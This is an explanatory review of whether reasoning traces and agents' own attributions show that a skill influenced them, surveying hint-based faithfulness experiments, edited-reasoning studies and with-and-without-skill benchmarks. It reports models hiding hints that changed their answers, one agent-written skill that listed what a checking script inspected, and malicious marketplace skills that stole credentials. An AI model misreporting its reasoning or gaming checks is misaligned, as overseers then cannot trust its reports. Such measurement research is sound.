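# Do reasoning traces show that a language agent used a skill? The evidence and how to test it

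## Skills, traces and the meanings of "use"

A language agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading and writing files, running commands and searching the web. This software, called the harness, supplies the tools, runs the actions that the model requests and records them. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are harnesses.

An agent skill is a named, reusable file of instructions that an agent can load for one kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or reviewing a code change. Anthropic introduced the common format in October 2025. By July 2026, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) had collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories. About half are byte-for-byte duplicates, leaving 1,877,981 distinct texts. Both totals are lower bounds because the search could not reach private repositories.

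People who run agents with skills want to know whether a skill had any effect. The easiest way to find out is to read the reasoning the agent wrote before answering, or to ask the agent. The reliability of either method depends first on what "used the skill" means, and the phrase can express at least six different claims.

### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder with one mandatory file, SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires two fields at the top of that file, a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow as ordinary text in any form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

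Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF documents. Its main file covers general work with PDFs, a separate file, forms.md, explains how to fill in forms, and a Python script extracts the form fields from a document.

Skill files vary in what they contain. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, classified the sections of 238 skill files from popular repositories. Step-by-step instructions appeared in 49.2% of them, rules in 39.1%, prerequisites in 31.1%, pointers to reference files in 31.1%, conditions for invoking the skill in 23.1% and ready-made scripts in 5.9%. They worked from section headings, so they will have missed steps written without a heading. Even so, many skills seem closer to a page of rules and background than to a procedure, which makes it hard to test whether an agent used them by checking whether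 it followed steps.

Most skill files are short. Those for software engineering average 2,078 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and 90% have no more than 4,150, according to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026). Most public skill files cover programming tasks. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) reports debugging in 53.1% of files and documentation in 51.0%; some files cover both. At least 14.4% contain explicit signs that an AI system generated them.

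### How the text reaches the model

Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* describes three stages for loading skills, which it calls "progressive disclosure". At the start of a session, the harness finds the installed skills and puts only their names and descriptions into the model's context (the text the model works from). These take roughly 50 to 100 tokens per skill. The full SKILL.md enters the context when the model selects the skill as relevant to the task. Reference files and scripts come later, if the instructions call for them.

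In Anthropic's PDF example, the context starts with the general instructions, the list of skills and the user's request. The model then runs a command to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md, reads forms.md, and goes on to the task. It can run the Python script without reading its code.

Three details of this mechanism matter to anyone who later tries to reconstruct a run.

- Most harnesses leave the selection to the model, with no fixed matching rule. A vague description can therefore keep a good skill from loading, and as Destefanis and colleagues point out, no compiler or type checker verifies that choice.
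- Loading leaves different marks in different harnesses. The model may open the file with its ordinary file-reading tool or call a dedicated skill tool. The user may also type a command that makes the harness insert the text, in which case the model takes no action at all.
- Loaded text can disappear. When the context fills up, some harnesses cut or summarise older messages, and Agent Skills warns that the model then carries on without the skill's instructions and without any visible error.

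### Tools, prompts and memories

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines a skill as four parts, *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*). *C* is the applicability condition, a function that takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill fits the situation and 0 if not. *π* is the policy, which maps what the agent has seen and done so far to its next action. *T* is the termination condition, which determines when the skill is done, and *R* is the interface through which an agent or a program calls the skill. A SKILL.md file matches this definition only roughly. Its description corresponds to *C* and its instructions to *π*, but the format doesn't require an author to specify *T*.

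A tool is a single action with a fixed interface, such as a web search or a file write. A skill can tell the agent when to call a tool, in what order and with what precautions, but it has no effect until a harness gives its text to a model. A one-off prompt may contain the same advice but lacks a skill's stable identity. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* that people can retrieve, revise and share a skill as a unit. They can also delete it and run the task again, which makes its influence testable. A skill also differs from a memory of past runs, which stores what happened rather than prescribing how to act.

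In practice, skills overlap with prompt templates and memories. A skill can contain a prompt template, and Anthropic suggests having the agent turn its own successes and mistakes into a new skill, so a skill can also contain memories rewritten as advice.

### Three records of a run

After a run, an evaluator may have three kinds of record.

The *reasoning trace* is the reasoning text that the agent produced and the evaluator can read. The model generates this text word by word, like all its other output, and the text is not a direct record of the model's internal computation.

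The *action log* is the harness's record of the files the agent read and wrote, the commands it ran, the tools it called and the skills it loaded. It does not depend on the model's description of its own conduct, so it is good evidence of what the agent did. It can show that the agent opened a file, but not what difference the file made.

The *attribution* is the agent's own statement of which skill it used, normally in reply to a question. Hu and colleagues ask the question only after the agent has committed its answer, because an agent that expects to account for its skills might work differently. They store the answer and the attribution separately and then compare them.

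### Six claims in one phrase

One invented example illustrates all six. A firm gives its agent a skill called invoice-tax, for adding 20% sales tax to an invoice. The skill contains a house rule to calculate the tax on each line and round it to the cent before adding up the lines. Without the skill, the agent adds up the lines first and rounds once at the end. For lines of €10, €20 and €30, both methods give €72.00. For three lines of €10.02, the house rule gives €36.06 and the agent's default method gives €36.07.

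"The agent used invoice-tax" may mean only that the skill was *available*, meaning that the harness listed it. The harness configuration is enough to establish this, and it is true of every session in which the firm has the skill installed, even one in which the agent translates a letter. A stronger claim is that the agent *loaded* the skill, so that its full text entered the context. The action log is the right evidence for this claim. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares agents with and without skills, counts a run as loading a skill if the log shows the agent reading or invoking one of the task's skills. In experiments that supply the skill's text along with the problem, such as those of Hu and colleagues, any available skill is also loaded.

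An evaluator can tell whether the agent *mentioned* the skill by reading the trace or the attribution. A mention does not imply that the agent loaded the skill, because the name and description are in the context from the start, and an agent can write "following invoice-tax" without having opened the file. A mention also does not imply that the agent *followed the steps*. To establish that, the evaluator has to compare the skill's procedure with the calculation the agent carried out, and look for tax rounded line by line. An agent could also round line by line without the skill, having picked up the practice in training or from an old invoice in the same folder.

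The *result depended* on the skill if it would have been different without it. To test this, the evaluator needs a no-skill run, which repeats the task on the same system with only the skill removed. Hu and colleagues define reliance as 1 if the final answers of the two runs differ and 0 if they agree. To test whether the skill *helped*, the evaluator also needs the correct answer. Their measure of utility is +1 if only the run with the skill is correct, −1 if only the no-skill run is correct, and 0 otherwise.

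Five invented runs show how the claims come apart. The correct total follows the house rule except where the table gives another.

| Invented run | Available | Loaded | Mentioned | Steps followed | Result depended on it | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10, €20, €30: agent loads and cites the skill, rounds by line, gets €72.00 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Three lines of €10.02: same conduct, gets €36.06 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
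| Three lines of €10.02: same, but agent never names the skill | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Three lines of €10.02, contract requires one rounding at the end (€36.07): agent applies the house rule, gets €36.06 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no, it did harm |
| €10, €20, €30: agent cites the skill unopened, rounds once, gets €72.00 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

In the run at the top, the agent opened the skill file, followed its instructions and credited it, and the trace may be entirely accurate. But the agent would have reported €72.00 without the skill too. It used the skill in the sense that it followed the firm's procedure, although the skill did not change the total for this invoice. Comparing answers with and without the skill cannot show that the agent followed it when the agent's usual approach would have given the same answer.

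An answer can also depend on a skill whose instructions the agent didn't follow. Suppose the agent loads invoice-tax, ignores the rounding rule, and overlooks one line of the invoice because it has more text to handle. The skill has changed the total, but not through anything it prescribes. The total could also have changed by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the skill's content mattered. The evidence becomes strong when answers change more often than they would by chance or with any other added text of the same length.

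In benchmark tests, Li and colleagues found that skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but that a high rate of loading skills did not guarantee a high rate of solved tasks. Many of the remaining failures came after the agent had opened the skill.

### Who needs which claim

A buyer cares whether a skill helps with the buyer's own tasks. Marketplaces mostly offer names, descriptions and popularity figures, and *SkillsVote* (2026), a paper on managing large skill collections, points out that none of these is evidence of how a skill performs when an agent runs it.

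Maintainers more often worry that a skill has stopped mattering. As models improve, a skill that once filled a gap can become redundant or start to override better behaviour. An article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends running the task with and without the skill, and retiring the skill if the agent does as well without it. A maintainer who relies on mentions in traces instead could keep a skill that agents cite but that no longer affects their answers, or delete one that changes their answers without appearing in any trace.

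Auditors have a wider problem, because a skill can do damage without affecting the answer. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The O'Reilly article cites a scan of 31,132 community skills in which 26.1% had at least one exploitable vulnerability. If a bundled script copies a password file while the agent adds up an invoice correctly, comparing final totals won't reveal the theft. The auditor has to know what the agent loaded and ran, and the action log is better evidence of that than the answer or the agent's account.

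### Faithfulness

A reasoning trace is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. It is unfaithful if it omits something that changed the answer or gives a reason that had no effect on it.

Hu and colleagues distinguish this property from whether the agent credits the right skill, and argue that neither guarantees the other. In the €72.00 run with the skill loaded, the trace may show exactly the arithmetic that led to the total, while the agent credits a skill even though removing it would not have changed that total. The agent may also be right that invoice-tax changed the total in a €36.06 run, even if the trace omits half the arithmetic.

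## Experiments on whether stated reasoning reports what influenced a model

To test whether a trace reports what influenced an answer, experimenters have to know the influence in advance. They usually add a hint to a question, confirm that the model's answer changed, and then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to hard reasoning tasks, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models followed these features in their answers but never mentioned them in their reasoning.

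In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the design to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice exam questions. By Young's account, when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young then ran a similar test on twelve models with openly available weights, using 498 questions. It has four steps:

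1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. The model answers it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours that option.
3. Young keeps the run only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one. If the model first chose B and the hint pointed to C, a switch to C counts, but a switch to D does not.
4. A judge model reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

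The faithfulness rate is the share of kept runs with an acknowledgement. Hints in text form changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, and the judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of those. Individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The kind of hint mattered more than the number of parameters a model uses, which explained almost none of the variation. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

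These percentages can vary widely with the test and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient. When Young also scored the same traces with keyword rules, using three other judge models for unclear cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword rules accept any trace that mentions the professor's opinion, even if it then argues for the answer on other grounds, whereas the main judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that opinion.

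The result also depends on whether the evaluator reads the reasoning trace or the final answer. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

### Helpful hints and changes by chance

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 LessWrong post, disputes the claim in Anthropic's documentation that recent Claude models no longer followed such hints often enough for the test to work. An automated research system developed at Redwood Research reran the test on thirty models, and all of them still followed some hints. The rerun could not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1, and the rate again depended heavily on the judge. For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, so their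 rates are not comparable with those of older models.

Its most relevant result for skills is that all thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from chance. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model first got the question wrong, and the model may get such a question right on a second try even without the hint. The rerun therefore repeated these questions without the hint, for five attempts in all, and dropped any that the model answered correctly at least once. That removed about 41% of the questions and cut the gap to 19 points.

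So a single run without the hint is a poor baseline, and so is a single run without the skill. The remaining gap also makes traces less reliable as evidence of skill use, because people install skills to help. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same pattern holds for skills, traces will be least informative about the skills that help.

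### What silence about a hint means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against calling a trace unfaithful just because it leaves out the hint, since that assumes a step-by-step narrative can capture everything the model computes. The version published in 2026 reports that hints can change a prediction through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions them.

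*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests how that happens. It resampled parts of the reasoning many times and found that unmentioned hints had a subtle, cumulative effect on the text, which persisted after the hints were removed. For example, a hint towards C might lead the model to write a little more in favour of C at each step, until the written argument supports C by itself. The argument would then be a real cause of the answer, but the trace would still not mention the hint that slanted it.

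*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard benchmarks with no hints added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time.

### Editing the reasoning

Hint experiments don't show whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Experimenters test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. According to Young, the effect on the answer varied substantially across tasks.

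If a model's answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, the model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and ignored it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. A model may also be able to do the task without writing out its reasoning. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, as *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes them, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did, which probably doesn't mean it was more honest than they were.

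Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, combined the two designs by planting the influence inside the model's reasoning. They asked three models for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the reasoning telling the model to leave Einstein out. The "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, while the "plausible" version said that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They used 50 such questions and sampled each 100 times per model and condition.

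| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, extreme | Item listed, plausible | Insertion disclosed, extreme | Insertion disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the lists, but the evidence on disclosure is weaker because Hao and colleagues describe their procedure inconsistently. They say in one place that they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 runs with an insertion. If they asked it every time, the totals include lists that did contain Einstein and so had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of plausible runs, so its disclosure rate among actual omissions could be as high as 63%, rather than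 35.3%. The disclosure rates for the extreme insertions would be low under either reading.

Where the text appears also matters. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put the same instruction in the user's message, and the model attributed the omission to the user's request. Skills also reach the model from outside, as files, so the low disclosure rates for inserted thoughts may not apply to them.

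### Edited reasoning in agents that act

Agents complicate these experiments because their answers also depend on what their tools return. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* (2025) controls for this by holding the evidence fixed. It tests whether writing out particular reasoning steps, rather than edited reasoning or only an answer, changes the probability that the evidence supports the final answer.

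Suppose a search returns a page saying that a bridge opened in 1932, and the agent's reasoning repeats the date. The experimenter changes the date in the reasoning to 1923 and leaves the page alone. If the agent still answers 1932, it has probably gone back to the page. If it answers 1923, it has followed the altered reasoning and given an answer that the page doesn't support. If the agent could search again during the test, a changed answer might instead reflect a new page.

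Small edits to a reasoning trace can fail to change an agent's action because the rest of the trace still supports the original one. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents on tasks where the right command depends on whether a file is locked, and replaced the words about the lock in the agent's reasoning with their opposite. For Qwen3-8B, a score for how strongly the model treated the file as locked fell from 8.8 to 2.5, which is still on the "locked" side. No edited trace led an agent to move a locked file, and across two models the edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair of tasks. The agent may have acted on its later conclusions and plan, which the edit left in place.

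Experiments that edited robot models' reasoning have had mixed results. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a robot model received an instruction naming the wrong object. Replacing its reasoning with reasoning about the right object raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. When the instruction was correct, putting the wrong object into the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. But *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found no detectable effect on success in another robot model, DeepThinkVLA. The model succeeded 89.0% of the time with corrected reasoning, 90.0% with gibberish and 91.0% with no reasoning at all, though the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. The commands to the robot's gripper did differ from the original run in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited traces, so a robot's behavior can change without a detectable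 change in its success rate.

### When the task needs written reasoning

The best case for trusting traces comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that the reasoning is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report. A model has little need to write down a hint such as "the answer is A", since it can use the hint without intermediate steps. If the hint requires a calculation that the model can't do without writing out the steps, those steps should appear in the trace. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an Alignment Forum post, similarly attributes much of what traces contain to the model's need for intermediate results.

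METR tested this with 131 clues of varying difficulty. The questions were maths problems that each model had failed in ten out of ten attempts, with whole-number answers that would be very hard to guess, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. METR measured a clue's difficulty by estimating the probability the model gave to the clue's solution without any written reasoning. It counted a clue as requiring reasoning if this probability was 1% or less. The three hints it copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial by this measure, because every model gave their solutions a probability of 99% or more.

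Among 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's test is looser than the one in the hint experiments. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes in its trace that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace passes METR's test because it shows every step, but it fails the stricter test because it misreports where the calculation came from. Models were not reliably faithful under the stricter test, even on complex clues.

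METR also gave OpenAI's o3 model the maths problem and the trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

Later evidence partly fits METR's argument. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026), a pilot study, altered the model's internal states to estimate how much of the reasoning's influence on an answer passes through the written text. The estimate was close to zero on many question-answering items but reached 0.56 on some logic problems. METR would predict a difference in this direction, but even 0.56 leaves much of the influence outside the text.

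Detecting a skill's influence is harder than the task METR's detector performed. When a model can't solve a problem and decodes an email to get the answer, its trace looks nothing like honest mathematical work. A skill often recommends what a competent model would do anyway, so the traces with and without it may look the same. Traces should be more useful when a skill has an unusual rule that takes several written steps to apply, such as invoice-tax's rounding of each line, though the agent could still have learned the rule elsewhere.

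### A faithful trace and a correct skill credit

An evaluator can test whether a skill influenced an agent by also running the agent without it, which doesn't require knowing whether the reasoning trace is faithful. Hu and colleagues treat this test as a complement to faithfulness tests, which are still needed to judge the reasoning itself.

Two invented cases show how the two tests can disagree. An agent has a skill called Forward Chaining, which tells it to apply rules only in the stated direction. The rules are that all managers have badges and that all managers may enter the vault. The agent must say whether these rules establish that Ana may enter.

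One task asks whether Ana may enter the vault. The agent writes that managers may enter the vault and Ana is a manager, so the answer is yes. Assume that it did reach the answer by this reasoning. It then credits the Forward Chaining skill. But when the evaluator deletes the skill and repeats the task several times, the agent gives the same derivation and answer every time. The trace is faithful, but the agent is wrong to credit the skill if that means the answer depended on it.

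In the other task, the agent knows only that Ana has a badge. Without the skill, it repeatedly reasons backwards from the badge to the conclusion that Ana is a manager, and wrongly answers yes. With the skill, it answers no and writes in its trace only that nothing given establishes that Ana may enter. The agent considered the backward step and rejected it because of the skill's rule, but left this out of the trace. It still correctly credits Forward Chaining, as the repeated runs confirm.

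## Benchmarks that run tasks with and without skills

The most common way to evaluate skills is to run a whole set of tasks with skills available and again without them, and report how much higher the pass rate is with skills.

### What SkillsBench measures

The latest version of SkillsBench contains 87 tasks from eight domains. In one task, the agent has to use US government records to find river stations at risk of flooding. In another, it has to turn sales data into an Excel pivot table. Each run starts in a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own software and files), and a script marks the finished work as pass or fail. Depending on the condition, the container holds either no skills or the skills chosen for that task, usually one to three. The task text never names the skills, so the agent has to notice them itself.

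Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three runs per task in each condition, 9,396 runs in all. They averaged the three runs of each task, then the tasks, so every task counts equally. The mean pass rate over all 18 combinations rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points.

They also report a normalised gain, the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the skills close:

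*g* = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness rose from 51.5% without skills to 67.3% with them, which closed 32.6% of the gap to 100%. Grok 4.3 gained more points, rising from 22.8% to 41.7%, but closed only 24.4% of its gap. The mean share closed across all combinations of model and harness is 25.5%.

Every combination improved, by anything from 4.1 to 25.7 points. This selection includes both extremes and the three models that Li and colleagues ran in two harnesses:

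| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Runs that opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 68.2% |
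| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 74.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 46.4% |

The same model with the same skills can gain several points more in one harness than in another. How often the agent opens a skill doesn't fully explain this, since Opus 4.7 opened skills more often in OpenHands and gained less there.

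Gains also differ by subject, from 28.8 points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues suggest that skills add most where models saw little of the relevant procedure in training. The results on the flood task fit this explanation. Without skills, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill gave the probability distribution that US government hydrologists use for floods and instructions for fitting it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

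The pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when skills were available. The largest falls were 7.4 percentage points, on an exam-scheduling task and a network-security task. Each task has 54 runs per condition, so 7.4 points is a difference of four passes, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues read the logs of tasks that got worse and found skills that prescribed a heavy optimisation method where a simple one would have been enough, or a tool that the agent couldn't debug. These explanations are plausible, but anyone who looks for causes only in the tasks that got worse will probably find some, even if the falls were due to chance.

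### Why the average gain may be too high

Li and colleagues chose tasks on which skills were likely to matter. Their rules for contributors required tasks to be "significantly easier with Skills", and their reviewers rejected tasks with no measurable difference between results with and without skills. They also took skills from the top quarter on their own quality scale, and the benchmark's skills average 10.1 points out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The gain from an ordinary public skill on an ordinary task is therefore probably smaller than 16.6 points, though the benchmark doesn't show by how much.

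*SkillsBench Review*, which critiques an earlier version with 84 tasks and a gain of 16.2 points, found that the same person had submitted both the task and the skill in every case it examined. One task asks the agent to compare hedge fund holdings in the second and third quarters of 2025, and its skill included a script for comparing exactly those two quarters. Li and colleagues forbid task-specific values in skills and screen for them, but the screening seems to have missed this one at that stage. In the latest version, the skill raised this task's pass rate from 0% to 68.5%, the third-largest gain of any task.

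The review also objects that automatic checks exclude work that calls for judgement, such as assessing whether a non-compete clause is enforceable, and that nobody measured how often professionals do the remaining tasks. Its complaint about tiny samples applies less to the current version. In the earlier version, the largest gain, 51.9 points for healthcare, was based on two tasks, whereas the smallest current domain has five. That is still a small sample, and Li and colleagues advise against drawing general conclusions from their two smallest domains.

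Even a gain measured on representative tasks would not show what caused it. Skills lengthen the text the model works from, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a placebo text of the same length.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues added a condition in which the agent wrote its own skills. One session read the task and wrote skill files without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those files. The pass rate was lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

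In ten of twelve action logs examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never listed, read or mentioned the generated files. Li and colleagues picked logs with extreme results, so this proportion is not an estimate for all runs. But if the agent never opened a file, the file's content can't explain why it did worse than with no file. Some other difference between the conditions probably contributed, so the worse results don't necessarily mean that models write bad skills.

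Claude Code had a different problem because both sessions shared one run. On one task, writing the skill used up the run before the solving session produced anything. The condition's clearest success is also suspect, because the first session had worked inside the test environment and wrote a skill listing the page elements that the checking script inspects.

Some generated skills did mislead the agent. One gave millimetres as the unit of a 3D scan and included a conversion that made the object's mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. But the maintainers later changed that task's checker to also accept answers based on millimetres, so even this example is not clear-cut.

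### A hand-picked skill and a library

SkillsBench installs the right skills for each task. A deployed agent may have dozens installed, most of them irrelevant, and has to recognise from their short descriptions which one applies. The opening rates in the table suggest that recognising the right skill matters, since some agents did not open the skills in about half of their runs, even though the skills had already been chosen for the task.

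*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure how much an agent's performance drops when it must choose a skill itself. Each task is run in three conditions: with no skill, with a skill selected by a person, and with an installed library from which the agent must choose. In an invented example, an agent scores 40% with no skill, 60% with the selected skill and 48% with the library. The selected skill adds 20 points and the library adds 8, so the agent loses 12 points by having to find the skill itself.

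The design runs each of these conditions on all eleven models in all four harnesses, with the agent's memory off and on. Notes from an earlier attempt can help an agent in the same way a skill does, so an evaluator who leaves memory on can't tell which one helped. With three repeats, the design comes to 3,168 runs.

The November 2026 version contains no results because the runs are still in progress. The results will cover only four tasks, two in materials science and two in biology. The review checked whether skills in SkillsBench give away the answer. Outsiders will find that hard to check here, because Dong and colleagues describe each skill's purpose but don't publish its text.

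### Comparing different tasks

Comparing the runs in which an agent opened a skill with the runs in which it didn't can give a misleading estimate of the effect of using a skill. An evaluator might make this comparison because an average over all tasks includes those on which the agent never looked at a skill. With skills available, the model Kimi K2.6 passed 57.3% of the runs in which it opened one, according to the published SkillsBench counts. Its overall pass rate implies that it passed just under 50% of the others, a difference of about 8 points. But across all tasks, the same model did 20.6 points better with skills available than without them.

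The most likely explanation is that the two groups of runs contain different tasks. The agent decides when to open a skill, and it may do so mainly on hard tasks, where its pass rate would be low anyway. If it opened skills mainly on easy tasks, the skills would look more helpful than they are. This is selection bias, and collecting more runs doesn't remove it.

In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) call the comparison between tasks with and without a fetched skill "aggregate retrieval lift" and describe it as the standard approach. The main skill benchmarks don't use it. SkillsBench and *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han and colleagues, 2026), which covers software engineering, compare matched runs of the same tasks. Cho and Park object that these benchmarks average over the whole set, which dilutes the effect of the skills that agents do fetch.

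### The Retrieval-Invoked Actual-Use Effect

Their alternative, the Retrieval-Invoked Actual-Use Effect (RAE), keeps the matched runs but counts only the tasks on which the agent searched for a skill and received one.

Each task gets the same score as in Hu and colleagues' measure of utility: +1 for a helpful flip (only the run with the skill library is correct), −1 for a harmful flip (only the run without it is correct) and 0 otherwise. Adding up the scores over any set of tasks gives the number of helpful flips minus the number of harmful ones. RAE is the average score over the tasks on which the search returned a skill:

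RAE = (helpful flips − harmful flips) / (tasks on which a skill was returned)

Dividing the flips on all tasks by the number of all tasks gives the whole-benchmark effect instead. Every task belongs to one group or the other, so the whole-benchmark effect is a weighted average:

whole-benchmark effect = (share of tasks with a skill returned × RAE) + (share without × effect on those tasks)

The unpaired comparison and RAE can lead to opposite conclusions, as in a hypothetical test with 20 tasks. The agent fetches a skill on ten fairly easy tasks but not on ten hard ones.

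| | Skill returned | No skill returned | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Right without the library | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Helpful flips | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful flips | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Right with the library | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The unpaired comparison uses only the bottom row. The agent got 60% of tasks right where it fetched a skill and 30% where it didn't, a difference of +30 points. RAE is (1 − 3) / 10, or −20 points. The effect on the other ten tasks is +10 points, so the whole-benchmark effect is the average of the two, −5 points. The last column gives the same figure, because two tasks flipped from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, and (2 − 3) / 20 is −5 points.

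The +30 comes from differences in task difficulty. Even without skills, the agent scored 60 points higher on the tasks for which it would fetch one when it could. In general, the unpaired difference equals this initial gap, plus RAE, minus the effect on the remaining tasks. Here that is 60 − 20 − 10 = 30. The unpaired comparison is therefore reliable only if the initial gap is small and the library doesn't affect tasks where the agent fetches nothing.

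### Results for 17 models

Cho and Park tested 17 models on short Python problems from two benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and on competition mathematics from Math500. They drew three samples of 80 tasks from MBPP+. The agent could search a small library of nine skills for coding and eight for mathematics. Each search added the full text of the three best keyword matches to the context. In the matched run, they removed the search tool and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

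Four models never received a skill on the coding tasks, which left 13 for comparison. The unpaired comparison and RAE had opposite signs for 5 of these 13 models on the first MBPP+ sample, 6 on the second, 3 on the third, and 3 on HumanEval+. In 10 of the 14 MBPP+ disagreements, fetching a skill looked beneficial in the unpaired comparison but RAE was negative. In the other 4, and in all 3 on HumanEval+, fetching a skill looked harmful in the unpaired comparison but RAE was positive.

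Some of these disagreements are tiny. For example, GLM4-32B counts as a disagreement on the second sample with +1.8 and −1.4 points. The cases below are based on more flips. They also include Mistral Small, where the two measures agree.

| Model and tasks | Unpaired difference | RAE | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Tasks with a skill returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
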